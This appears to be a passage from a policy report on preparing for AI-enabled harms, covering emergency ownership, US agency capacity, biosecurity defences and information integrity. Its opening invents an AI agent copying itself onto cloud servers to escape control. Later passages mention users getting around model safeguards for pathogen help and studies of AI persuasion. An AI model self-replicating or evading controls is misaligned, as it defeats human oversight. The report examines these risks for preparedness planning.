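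The comparison could reveal problems that are invisible in any single plan. In an invented example, an AI agent has copied itself onto servers at three cloud companies. The developer plans to alert the cloud companies, which plan to shut down the copies once a government agency confirms the threat. The agency plans to confirm it after receiving a technical report from the developer, but the developer's plan doesn't include sending one. Each plan is sensible on its own, but if everyone follows them, the agency never confirms the threat and the cloud companies don't shut down the copies.

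Mengesha would reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing or eligibility for government contracts. Filers might also put up bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when their own stated conditions arose. The bonds are the most promising idea because they tackle free riding directly. In the example with ten companies, suppose each had promised its $10 million and put up an $8 million bond. Breaking the promise would cost a company $10.5 million, made up of the bond and $2.5 million in extra expected losses, so paying would be slightly cheaper. But companies have little reason to volunteer for a bond that size, so a government would probably have to require it.

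One objection is that rival countries and companies won't reveal their plans to each other. Mengesha agrees that a global registry is unrealistic for now and suggests starting with a single country, a pair of allies or one industry. Another objection is that nobody could enforce the plans. Mengesha replies that starting with an imperfect system is better than waiting for a perfect one, since institutions learn by practising. A minimal version would need some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a simulated crisis.

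Mengesha also recognises that organisations might file impressive plans they can't or won't carry out, and that officials might mistake a full registry for readiness. This is probably the most serious problem. US states already score themselves much higher on planning than on moving or housing people. Rewarding the quality of written plans could widen that difference, so rewarding performance in drills would be better. Industry might also press the panel to leave out awkward scenarios, while agencies might push for ones that expand their own powers.

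Even a registry that worked well would only find unowned gaps. A legislature or a minister would still have to give each one an owner.

### How disaster planners assign owners

Governments have long assigned disaster work in advance. In the UK, each major risk has a lead government department that coordinates planning and response, so the health department led on pandemics. The US instead assigns responsibility by industry. Each critical infrastructure sector has a Sector Risk Management Agency, which brings the sector's owners and operators together through permanent channels for sharing information. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has this role for water.

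The International Health Regulations require every government to have a national contact point that the World Health Organization can reach at any hour. Governments must assess urgent health events within 48 hours and report any that might be an international emergency within 24 hours of the assessment.

All three arrangements make clear whom to call, but they have been less successful at ensuring that person can do the work.

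The British model struggled with Covid-19, which closed schools, borders and businesses that the health department didn't control. In 2024 the public inquiry into the pandemic recommended that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments, replace lead departments in leading preparation for emergencies that affect the whole country's systems at once.

The EPA had a clear duty to help protect water systems but uncertain authority to do it. In 2023 it told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems. Three states and two water industry groups sued, arguing that the agency had exceeded its powers. The court put the policy on hold, and the EPA withdrew it later that year. The agency still had its duty, but it had lost one of its main ways of checking whether utilities were protected.

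The health regulations have a similar weakness, since a contact point can report an outbreak without the power to contain it. Mengesha notes that countries' ability to carry out the regulations still lags behind their formal commitments.

The fourth part of ownership, the test, can disappear too. The US Cyber Safety Review Board began investigating major cyber incidents in 2022. After Chinese state-backed hackers read US government emails in 2023, the board found that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and that avoidable errors by the company had led to the breach. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, describes the board's review as accountability that Microsoft's own governance had failed to provide. But the board had part-time members and no power to demand evidence, and it completed only three major investigations. The Trump administration dismissed its members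 in early 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone networks. Officials said they would reconstitute the board at the right time.

The British and American experiences suggest using existing owners for AI harms that stay within one sector. The health department can lead when AI-assisted ransomware hits hospitals, because it already knows them. A runaway agent or an attack on several sectors at once needs a central body that can settle disputes between departments. Whichever body leads should have the legal power to inspect and give orders before the first emergency.

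### Proposals for AI

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over fears about misuse, without an agreed procedure for doing so (Hersman, 2026). Anthropic disputed the decision, saying the trigger was a narrow way around its safeguards. Access returned 18 days later, after the two sides reached an agreement. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* calls the episode a "pickup game", in which government and industry made up the rules as they went along.

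Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center. AI companies can see suspicious use of their models but don't know what the intelligence agencies know about the people behind it, and the agencies have the opposite problem. At the centre, security-cleared staff from both would combine what they know, test models against classified threats, judge whether sensitive data was safe to release, and pass on warnings in a crisis. They would start with biological risks, because cybersecurity already has better channels for sharing information.

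Under export control law, a company that passes on weapons-related findings can face civil penalties or prosecution, so saying nothing is often safer. Sharing information with competitors can also raise antitrust concerns. Hersman's proposal would therefore give companies legal protection when they share in good faith, and would bar the government from using what they share to punish them. The centre would receive patterns of suspicious activity but no logs that identify users, and would have no role in law enforcement or foreign intelligence collection.

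These limits make companies more likely to cooperate, but they also leave the centre responsible for sharing information and for very little of the response. If its analysts learned that someone was using a model to design a pathogen, another agency would have to find that person, and others would have to prepare for an outbreak. Hersman also leaves open which institution would house the centre and gives no budget. Companies and government would share the costs, which is a reasonable way to start but could make the centre dependent on the companies it evaluates.

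Writing for the Center for a New American Security in November 2025, Egan and colleagues proposed expanding the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. CAISI would become the lead agency for AI risks across the federal government, with 100 staff and $59.2 million a year: $34.2 million for staff, $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing.

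They would also set up an AI Security Review Board to replace the outside check that the US lost along with the Cyber Safety Review Board. It would have full-time members and the power to demand evidence. That power would be especially useful for AI because, as they point out, it may be unclear after an incident whether AI was involved. Of the proposals here, theirs covers the four parts of ownership most fully, with a lead agency, a costed budget and an outside check. It is weaker on authority, because naming CAISI as the lead wouldn't by itself let it order other departments to do anything.

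Others would give related jobs to different bodies. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* recommends that Congress make the Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department, the clearinghouse for reports of dangerous AI capabilities. Agencies would then lead working groups on particular risks. A June 2026 executive order puts the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026).

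These bodies would handle different information, so the plans don't necessarily conflict. But a company that discovered its model could both break into laboratory computers and help design a pathogen might have to report to four places, and each could assume another was dealing with the problem. Congress would need to decide which body makes sure somebody acts.

Small Wars Journal's article also calls for a revival of civil defence, including local stockpiles, first-aid training, and hospitals that can work with damaged computer systems. It rightly points out that disaster relief normally relies on help from unaffected regions, which may not be available if an AI-enabled attack hits many regions at once. This is a hidden ownership problem, because several states may be counting on the same neighbour's generators. However, the article spreads responsibility across political leaders, businesses,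 farmers and heads of household without saying who must provide most of the items, which makes the duty hard to enforce.

### What has happened to the agencies

While these proposals circulated, the main candidates for the work lost people, money or independence. CAISI, which the government has since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, about a sixth of what Egan and colleagues proposed. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of that of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports a smaller gap, with the British institute getting almost six times as much funding and employing over three times as many staff.

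The White House removed the centre's new director in April 2026, four days after he started. His replacement resigned within months, and in November the centre still had no permanent leader. Transformer reports that the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments in June. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that officials will soften or suppress its findings. The critics have a strong case while the findings stay unpublished, because outsiders can't check whether anyone has changed them.

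Legislation could make the centre more secure. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* also recommends that Congress increase the centre's funding and protect its mission from political turnover. This support is notable because the institute wants the centre to carry out the administration's AI priorities. But a committee vote is an early step, and authorising money doesn't guarantee that Congress will provide it.

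White House officials have disputed who is responsible for AI and cybersecurity. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. A White House spokesperson said they were working closely together. In October, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and dealings with industry (Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026)). The force could settle such disputes if it has authority over the departments involved, but otherwise it would become another party to them.

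Some of the work remains with the companies. In September Trump asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by early November his administration hadn't said how it would monitor them. The developers have the expertise and the money, but much of the damage from a failure would fall on other people, and the pact places no enforceable duty on the developers.

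CISA's decline affects the small water utilities most directly. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 employees, about a third of the workforce, have left since Trump took office, and that the acting director plans to hire about 300. McKay reports that Congress cut the agency's budget by around $300 million, less than the $495 million the administration wanted. The White House's 2027 proposal would leave CISA with $386 million less than in 2025.

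In late August CISA stopped offering infrastructure operators six kinds of free cybersecurity assessment, which it described as redundant. That may be true for a large power company that can hire its own assessors, but a utility with 12 employees probably can't. The small utility is still responsible for protecting its pumps and has lost a free way to check how well it does this. Democratic members of Congress have asked GAO to examine how the cuts have affected CISA's ability to protect infrastructure, since little is known about who, if anyone, has taken over the work.

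## Biosecurity: from screening orders to treating patients

Suppose an unfamiliar virus starts to spread in a large American city. Someone made it with help from AI, then either released it deliberately or let it escape by accident. Several defences could have prevented the outbreak or could still limit it, and each can have a capability target:

| Defence | Measurable target | Origin of the target |
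|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Over 80% of suppliers screen orders and customers; 90% recognise dangerous sequences in tests | A non-profit's goals for 2030 |
| Detection | Monitoring covers 80% of the population and flags an unfamiliar pathogen within a week | Invented |
| Attribution | Officials assess a biological threat within a week of getting a suitable sample | US strategy of 2022 |
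| Masks and clean air | Every essential worker has protection for 12 weeks; busy public buildings replace or filter their air five times an hour | Invented |
| Vaccines | 600 million doses within 200 days of identifying the virus | Invented |
| Essential services | Water, power and food suppliers keep running for six weeks with 40% of staff absent | Invented |

Much of the evidence on American capability comes from *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026). They argue that strong defences also deter attacks, because people are less likely to attempt one they expect to fail.

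### Screening DNA orders

Biologists can buy synthetic DNA from a company or make it themselves on a machine called a benchtop synthesizer. Screening means checking the requested sequence and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it.

The targets in the table come from Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, for the non-profit Sentinel Bio. If the 90% applies to suppliers that screen, meeting both targets would give a supplier chosen at random about a 72% chance of stopping a dangerous order (0.8 × 0.9). But customers choose their suppliers, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep outsiders from learning which suppliers are lax. Both targets count companies, so a supplier that fills half of all orders counts the same as one that fills a handful. It would be better to count orders as well.

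In 2025 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and other researchers showed that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening programs no longer recognised the DNA coding for them. They worked entirely on computers, so they didn't show how many of the redesigned proteins would function. Software makers then issued patches. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four patched programs on a harder version of the problem. Two performed robustly without further changes, exceeding the standard in the US screening framework, and upgrades improved the other two.

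This evidence about the software is encouraging, but it doesn't cover how many suppliers use it or what their staff do when it raises an alert, so the present gap in screening is unknown. Monrad and colleagues warn that AI agents may make many current screening procedures inadequate without further patches, and are prepared to give screening a lower priority if it becomes less robust than they had hoped.

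Most screening compares orders with a list of known dangerous organisms, so it works poorly for anything new. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would require software that predicts what a sequence does, whether or not it is on a list.

### Who has to screen

The US is making screening a condition of federal life sciences funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy the White House issued on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. Funding recipients will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders, and send every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA) to a verified screening service. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

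The policy assigns responsibilities fairly clearly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and verify the screening services, and the health department will work with the agriculture department to list approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. NIST will also run realistic tests on suppliers, which should finally produce a figure to compare with the 90% target, but NIST's duties depend on funding that Congress hasn't guaranteed.

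The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of human pathogen research in the US has no federal funding. That probably understates the problem, because someone planning an attack doesn't need federal funding.

Older equipment is another weakness. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University warns that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which summarises a report in *Science*. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many machines already in laboratories, but doesn't require it. Monrad and colleagues believe that nobody works full-time on securing these machines.

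Congress could extend screening to every supplier. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in January by a Republican and a Democrat, would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules, and the House has a similar bill. Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

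The UK relies on screening guidance it published in October 2024. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains that this guidance applies to all users and suppliers, including makers of benchtop machines, and tells suppliers to verify every customer's identity. The European Union has no fully harmonised mandatory framework, and no binding global standard exists, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggest that American rules may lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep access to the US market.

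Screening does little to prevent accidents in laboratories entitled to the material they ordered. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues found that commercial laboratories that run experiments for remote clients don't have to meet federal biosafety requirements unless they receive federal money. In July 2026 the White House issued a separate policy on high-risk research. The director of the National Institutes of Health said the policy would hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting such work, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

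### Noticing an unfamiliar pathogen

Hospitals are a poor place to discover a new disease if its symptoms resemble those of a common one. Covid-19 reached the US at the height of the flu season, and the systems that track symptoms in emergency departments couldn't distinguish the two.

Sewage can provide an earlier signal. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite studies that found the coronavirus in wastewater four to seven days before cases surged. Between 2021 and 2024 the federal government spent about $500 million on a wastewater network that covers roughly 47% of the population. That appears to be 33 percentage points short of a target of 80%.

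But the network mainly looks for pathogens it already has tests for. Finding an unfamiliar one requires metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample. The Nucleic Acid Observatory project is expanding the use of this method, but the US hasn't deployed it nationally. The gap for unfamiliar pathogens is therefore close to the full 80 points. Closing it would be expensive because sequencing costs much more than targeted tests, and most of the people outside the network live in smaller communities, where each new site covers fewer people.

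The US also has about 600 air samplers in a programme called BioWatch, which the government set up in 2003 to detect biological attacks. The samplers take 12 to 36 hours to produce a result and test only for known agents. BioWatch did not help detect Covid-19.

At least eight federal bodies share the work of monitoring, including the health, defence and agriculture departments and the FBI. A centre in the Department of Homeland Security has had the job of coordinating them since 2007, but it can't make them share data. Nobody has set national requirements for how many people monitoring should cover or how quickly it should detect an outbreak. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend that the White House set these requirements and put the defence and health departments jointly in charge, though a single lead department would avoid splitting the responsibility again.

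### Tracing where it came from

Attribution means working out whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and who was responsible. It has usually been slow. Investigators took nearly 20 years to attribute a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet Union to an accident at a weapons plant, and the origin of Covid-19 is still disputed.

Attribution is the only defence for which Sherwood-Randall and colleagues provide a full capability inventory:

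| Capability | Status in the US |
|---|---|
| Find known pathogens in samples from people, animals, plants and the environment | Exists in fragments |
| Recognise signs that a laboratory or an AI system created a pathogen | Early research |
| Spot signatures that match no known pathogen | Doesn't exist |
| Quickly combine health, farming, police and intelligence data | Doesn't exist |
| Get samples and data through foreign partners | Rapidly degrading |

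Research on tracing engineered DNA to its source laboratory is promising. In a 2020 contest, a machine-learning system identified the correct laboratory for 81.9% of a set of sequences. But such systems can recognise only laboratories in their training data, and laboratories that work with the most dangerous pathogens are largely absent from public collections. The contest result is therefore weak evidence of how well these systems would work in the cases that matter most.

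The official target is also weaker than it looks. It requires officials to assess a threat within a week, but not to identify who caused it. The week begins when they obtain a suitable sample, so they could meet the target even if a virus had been spreading unnoticed for two months.

During an outbreak, police want to preserve samples as evidence, while doctors and vaccine developers want to share them. A federal protocol provides a way to settle these conflicts, but Sherwood-Randall and colleagues found that no single authority is in charge of it. Cuts to biosecurity staff in the White House and elsewhere have made the protocol harder to carry out.

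### Masks and clean air

Masks and clean indoor air can slow an airborne disease before a vaccine is available. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend investing in the ability to supply protective equipment quickly, but their headline recommendation includes no quantity or deadline. A planner has to decide whom to protect and for how long in order to set a target.

Suppose a state has 400,000 essential workers, such as nurses, water operators and delivery drivers. If each uses one disposable mask per shift and works five shifts a week, protecting them for 12 weeks takes 24 million masks. If the state has 9 million in storage, it is 15 million short. It could store 15 million more, or it could give 250,000 of the workers a reusable respirator, which would cut the need for disposable masks by the same amount. The respirators would not count towards a target measured in masks, so it is better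 to count protected workers.

An air filter in a school removes some of the virus even if nobody knows there is an outbreak. Filters don't stop diseases from spreading by other routes, such as contaminated water. Ownership of this defence is weak because the building's owner pays for ventilation, while most of the benefit goes to the people inside and those they would otherwise infect. The current gap is unknown, but a government could estimate it by measuring airflow in a random sample of schools, clinics and care homes.

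### Making enough vaccine

During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers designed vaccine candidates in days and regulators authorised the first vaccines within months, but producing enough for the whole US took about a year longer. As AI speeds up design, production will account for an even larger share of the delay.

Suppose a country of 300 million people needs two vaccine doses for each person within 200 days of identifying a virus. Designing the vaccine takes 10 days, and factories can then make a million doses a day. If we ignore the time needed for trials, the factories would make 190 million doses by the deadline, leaving a gap of 410 million, or 68%. If AI cut the design time to one day, the gap would still be 67%. Doubling production instead would reduce it to 37%.

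The US government stockpiles finished medicines and funds the development of new ones, but neither programme reserves factories for an emergency. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a National Strategic Bio Readiness Reserve, in which companies would promise part of their laboratory and manufacturing capacity, perhaps 10%, in return for guaranteed government contracts. It is modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which airlines have committed planes and crews to the military since 1951. The government has activated the fleet three times. The proposal is sensible because the factories would stay in commercial use between emergencies, so their staff and equipment would be ready. It would need new legislation. The US would also have to test it, because switching a factory to a different product is harder than changing an airline's route.

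### Keeping services running

A severe outbreak would also keep people away from work because they are ill, afraid or caring for relatives. If the staff who run the water supply stay at home, hospitals may have to close even if they have enough medicine.

Averages can be misleading here. Suppose a water plant needs two qualified operators in its control room at all times, or 336 hours of work a week. If each operator can work 48 hours, the plant needs seven, and it employs ten. It can cope with 30% of them absent, but if 40% are absent, the remaining six can cover only 288 hours. A planner can easily test this by picking four names at random and asking the plant to write next week's rota without them. Responsibility for closing this gap falls first on each utility, although a small one may not have the money to train spare staff.

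### How the defences depend on one another

The US and South Korea both detected their first case of Covid-19 on 20 January 2020. South Korea quickly authorised public and private laboratories to test patients. American laboratories had the skill to do the same, but until late February regulations stopped them from using their own tests on patients without emergency authorisation, and the only authorised test was giving invalid results. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues note that South Korea contained its first outbreak without a national lockdown. The two countries differed in other ways, but the comparison shows that detecting an outbreak early achieves little if the next step in the response isn't ready.

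The value of early detection depends on the speed of the response. Suppose an outbreak in a country of 10 million people starts with 10 infections and the total doubles every five days. If nothing slows it, half the population will have caught the virus by about day 95. A vaccine that arrives 200 days after detection will come too late for most people, whether the country detects the virus on day 20 or day 30. Now suppose the country can distribute masks and tests within 20 days of detection. If it detects the virus on day 30, the response begins on day 50, after 10,240 infections. If it detects the virus on day 20, the response begins on day 40, after 2,560.

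A country with no supplies to distribute should therefore build them up before paying for faster detection, or do both at the same time. Clean air has extra value because it can protect people without another defence acting first.

Several defences can also depend on the same budget. In 2025 the US health department withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, including $8.9 billion tied to grants that pay for disease monitoring, outbreak detection and laboratory testing. A court ordered the grants restored for the 23 states that sued and the District of Columbia while the case continues. An assessor who scored detection, attribution and response separately might record three unrelated declines, although restoring one set of grants would help with all three.

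### How much AI raises the risk

Like Amodei, Scharfman and Strahle (2026) fear that AI will let many more people cause an outbreak. In *Biosecurity Strategy*, they argue that AI assistance can spread much faster than physical defences such as laboratories and stockpiles. They also expect engineered pathogens to avoid some of the trade-offs that limit natural ones.

The evidence on AI's usefulness is strong. War on the Rocks reported that OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, outperformed 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Models have improved greatly since. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds did significantly better with AI. There are also signs of demand. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries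 while asking its model for help enhancing pathogens or toxins.

Sceptics reply that designing a virus is extremely hard and that producing one takes expertise few malicious groups could assemble. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026) counts among them Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, who both know AI and have experience designing synthetic viruses. In March 2025 the US National Academies found that AI design tools couldn't yet create from scratch a virus capable of causing a pandemic.

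Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, takes a middle position. Scientists have already grown AI-designed viruses in the laboratory, and small teams can now do work that used to need large ones. For one common protein-design task, the share of designs that worked rose from about one in a thousand in 2022 to about half in 2025. But Kaelber thinks AI still can't invent an entirely new virus, and an attacker would need access to the biology supply chain. He therefore expects the near-term danger to resemble that of pandemics caused by known viruses.

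The main question is whether attackers lack knowledge or lack materials and practical skill. Troubleshooting tests measure knowledge, so they are weaker evidence than controlled trials of what a novice could achieve in a laboratory. But controlled trials can't measure how many people would attempt an attack.

This disagreement matters much more for screening than for defences that also work against natural pandemics. Suppose the chance of a severe natural pandemic is 2% a year, and AI adds either 0.1 or 3 percentage points. The total is 2.1% or 5%, so the case for vaccine factories is about 2.4 times as strong under the higher estimate. The case for screening, which does nothing about natural outbreaks, is 30 times as strong. A government that can't settle the argument can still invest confidently in vaccines, masks and clean air. Screening is worth having even at fairly low estimates because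 it costs little compared with a pandemic, but how much more to spend on it depends heavily on which estimate is right.

### The largest gaps without a clear owner

Detecting unfamiliar pathogens nationally is probably the clearest example of a gap that no single agency is responsible for. The US has almost no ability to do this, and the many agencies involved share the work without a common target or a coordinator that can give them orders.

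Emergency vaccine production is also far short of what a severe outbreak would require, and nobody is responsible for keeping factories ready. The government treats the biotechnology industry as a supporting part of healthcare rather than as its own critical infrastructure sector, so the industry has no dedicated council through which to plan for an emergency with federal agencies.

Protection during the months before a vaccine arrives may be an equally large gap, but the first step is to measure it. Employers, building owners and several levels of government share responsibility for masks and clean air. A health department could start by publishing how many essential workers it could protect today, and for how many weeks.

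The lack of screening for privately funded DNA orders is also an important gap, but it is closer to becoming someone's responsibility. Bills before Congress would assign the duty and the authority, although Congress would still have to provide the money.

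## Information integrity: keeping trustworthy information available

Damage to what people know has no measure comparable to the one for power cuts. When a storm cuts the electricity, the utility knows when the power failed, how many customers lost it and when it came back. It can multiply customers by hours to get a measure of the damage that even its critics can accept.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Information Integrity* (2024) defines information integrity as the result of an environment that gives people access to accurate, reliable, evidence-based and varied sources, exposes them to different ideas, and lets them make informed choices. The term is fairly new, and Yadav, Wanless and Lai found that researchers and policymakers don't define it consistently.

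Much of the harm is gradual. After testing chatbots on election questions, the AI Democracy Projects (2024) warned of a "steady erosion of the truth" through hundreds of small mistakes, which could eventually leave people too frustrated to vote. There is also no agreed unit for measuring the damage, since it isn't obvious whether ten people believing a false rumour about a candidate is worse than one person missing the deadline to register.

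People disagree about what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues describe the usual distinction between manipulation, which influences people without their full awareness, and rational persuasion, which relies on honest argument. Researchers don't agree on where the boundary lies. If a campaign's chatbot uses accurate statistics to change a thousand people's minds about immigration, political opponents may disagree about whether that is propaganda or civic education.

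The OECD's definition partly avoids this problem because it is mostly about what information people can get, and much less about what they believe. A government can measure whether trustworthy information is available without judging anyone's opinions.

### What to measure

False content during an emergency, organised persuasion and wrong answers from chatbots call for different capabilities. The targets below are invented.

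| Hazard | Capability target | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Forged messages in an emergency | Publish an official message that people can authenticate within 30 minutes of a forgery appearing, at any hour | Unannounced drill |
| Forged messages in an emergency | 95% of official images and videos still carry provenance data after people share them | Monthly sample from the main platforms |
| Organised persuasion | Find 80% of a network of coordinated accounts within seven days | Harmless test accounts planted by the platform |
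| Wrong answers from chatbots | No more than 1% of answers on voting procedures could mislead a voter, in any major language | Weekly test against the official rules |

A drill for the first target would show which steps take longest. Suppose a fake video of a mayor tells residents to evacuate. The city takes 25 minutes to notice it, 40 to reach someone who can confirm that it is fake, 30 to approve a correction and five to publish it. A faster alert system could save at most five of those 100 minutes. Letting the duty officer confirm and approve corrections might save an hour, at almost no cost.

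Provenance data is a signed digital record of who published a file and whether anyone has altered it since. It doesn't establish that the content is true, because a signed video can still contain lies. Assessors can therefore count signed files without judging what they say. Plenty of genuine footage has no such record, and platforms often strip it out, so a missing record proves little unless residents know that the mayor's office signs everything it publishes.

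Investigators can look for organised persuasion in how accounts behave instead of the opinions they express. The OECD defines "co-ordinated inauthentic behaviour" as artificially amplifying content through a coordinated effort, for instance with fake accounts. Shared logins and synchronised posting are evidence of this whatever the accounts are promoting, so a platform could test its detection with fake accounts that post only about a harmless topic such as gardening. The platform would have to run the test or permit it, because outsiders can't see most of the relevant data.

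### How accurate are chatbots about voting?

Public figures on response and detection times are scarce, but several groups tested chatbots before the November 2026 US midterm elections. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) covers 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 close races. The researchers took their questions verbatim from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

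In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have made a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers were wrong or out of date for one voting question in three, Copilot's for one in four and ChatGPT's for one in ten. When NPR reported the tests in November, Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit said it had got similar results on the web. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

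An average across products can mislead, because voters don't use them equally. If 90% of questions went to ChatGPT and 10% to Claude, about 12% of answers would be wrong or outdated. With an even split, the figure would be about 22%. A government tracking this rate should weight each product by how many voters use it.

Accuracy alone is also a poor target, because a chatbot can avoid mistakes by not answering. Innovating for the Public Good found that 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

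Other tests produced very different error rates. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) reported error rates of 8.2% for ChatGPT and 6.9% for Google AI in a preliminary round, and zero for both in the main round in early 2026. But the answers were often incomplete, and many didn't direct voters to official sources. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) described a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of election answers from four chatbots contained a factual error. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* reported that in the 2024 tests, a majority of testers rated about half the answers inaccurate. One answer from Meta's Llama 2 included the false claim that Californians could vote by text message.

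These figures can't establish a trend because the groups asked different questions and marked the answers differently. States United's two rounds are better evidence of improvement because it tested the same two products both times. Its figure of zero for ChatGPT doesn't necessarily contradict the later figure of one in ten, which includes outdated answers and comes from the last weeks before an election. For a capability target, the tester should fix the questions and marking rules in advance and keep repeating the test.

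The alternatives voters have to AI tools also matter. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have recommended an internet search over AI tools, but that the tools were becoming more accurate.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared how six chatbots and four search engines handled 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Working with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, the team tested each with two questions per story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They let a false story go unchallenged less often than the search engines did, even though a search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. The AI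 summaries that appear above search results did worse than ordinary links.

Fifteen stories is a small sample, and Google objected that few people ask such questions. The questions were also all in English, and a *Nature* study cited by NPR found that models described China's government more favourably when researchers asked in Chinese. Still, the result is reassuring for anyone who feared that state propaganda already dominated the main chatbots' answers.

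Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are rare. Publishing accurate information therefore helps protect even people who never visit the source. When chatbots answering in Spanish cited official sources, only 15% of the citations led to a page in Spanish, so election offices have room to improve.

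### How persuasive is AI?

Organised persuasion need not involve false statements, but experiments can measure how much it changes people's views. In 2025, AI chatbots seemed about as persuasive as ordinary campaign material. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, ran two experiments with 10,417 people and found no consistent difference between talking to a chatbot and watching a video of a human advocate. In the experiment that included a follow-up, more than half of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks.

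Newer models did better. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. In the first of two experiments, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. None of the chatbots refused the task.

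The hardest test so far pitted AI against skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. For the experiments on political opinions, the researchers recruited ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

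| Human persuaders | AI's advantage in opinion change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching, against an AI limited to human speed and length | 0.0 |

The last row suggests that the AI won by supplying more information more quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. A platform that limited automated accounts to human typing speed might therefore remove the AI's advantage in any one conversation, though a single operator could still run thousands of conversations at once.

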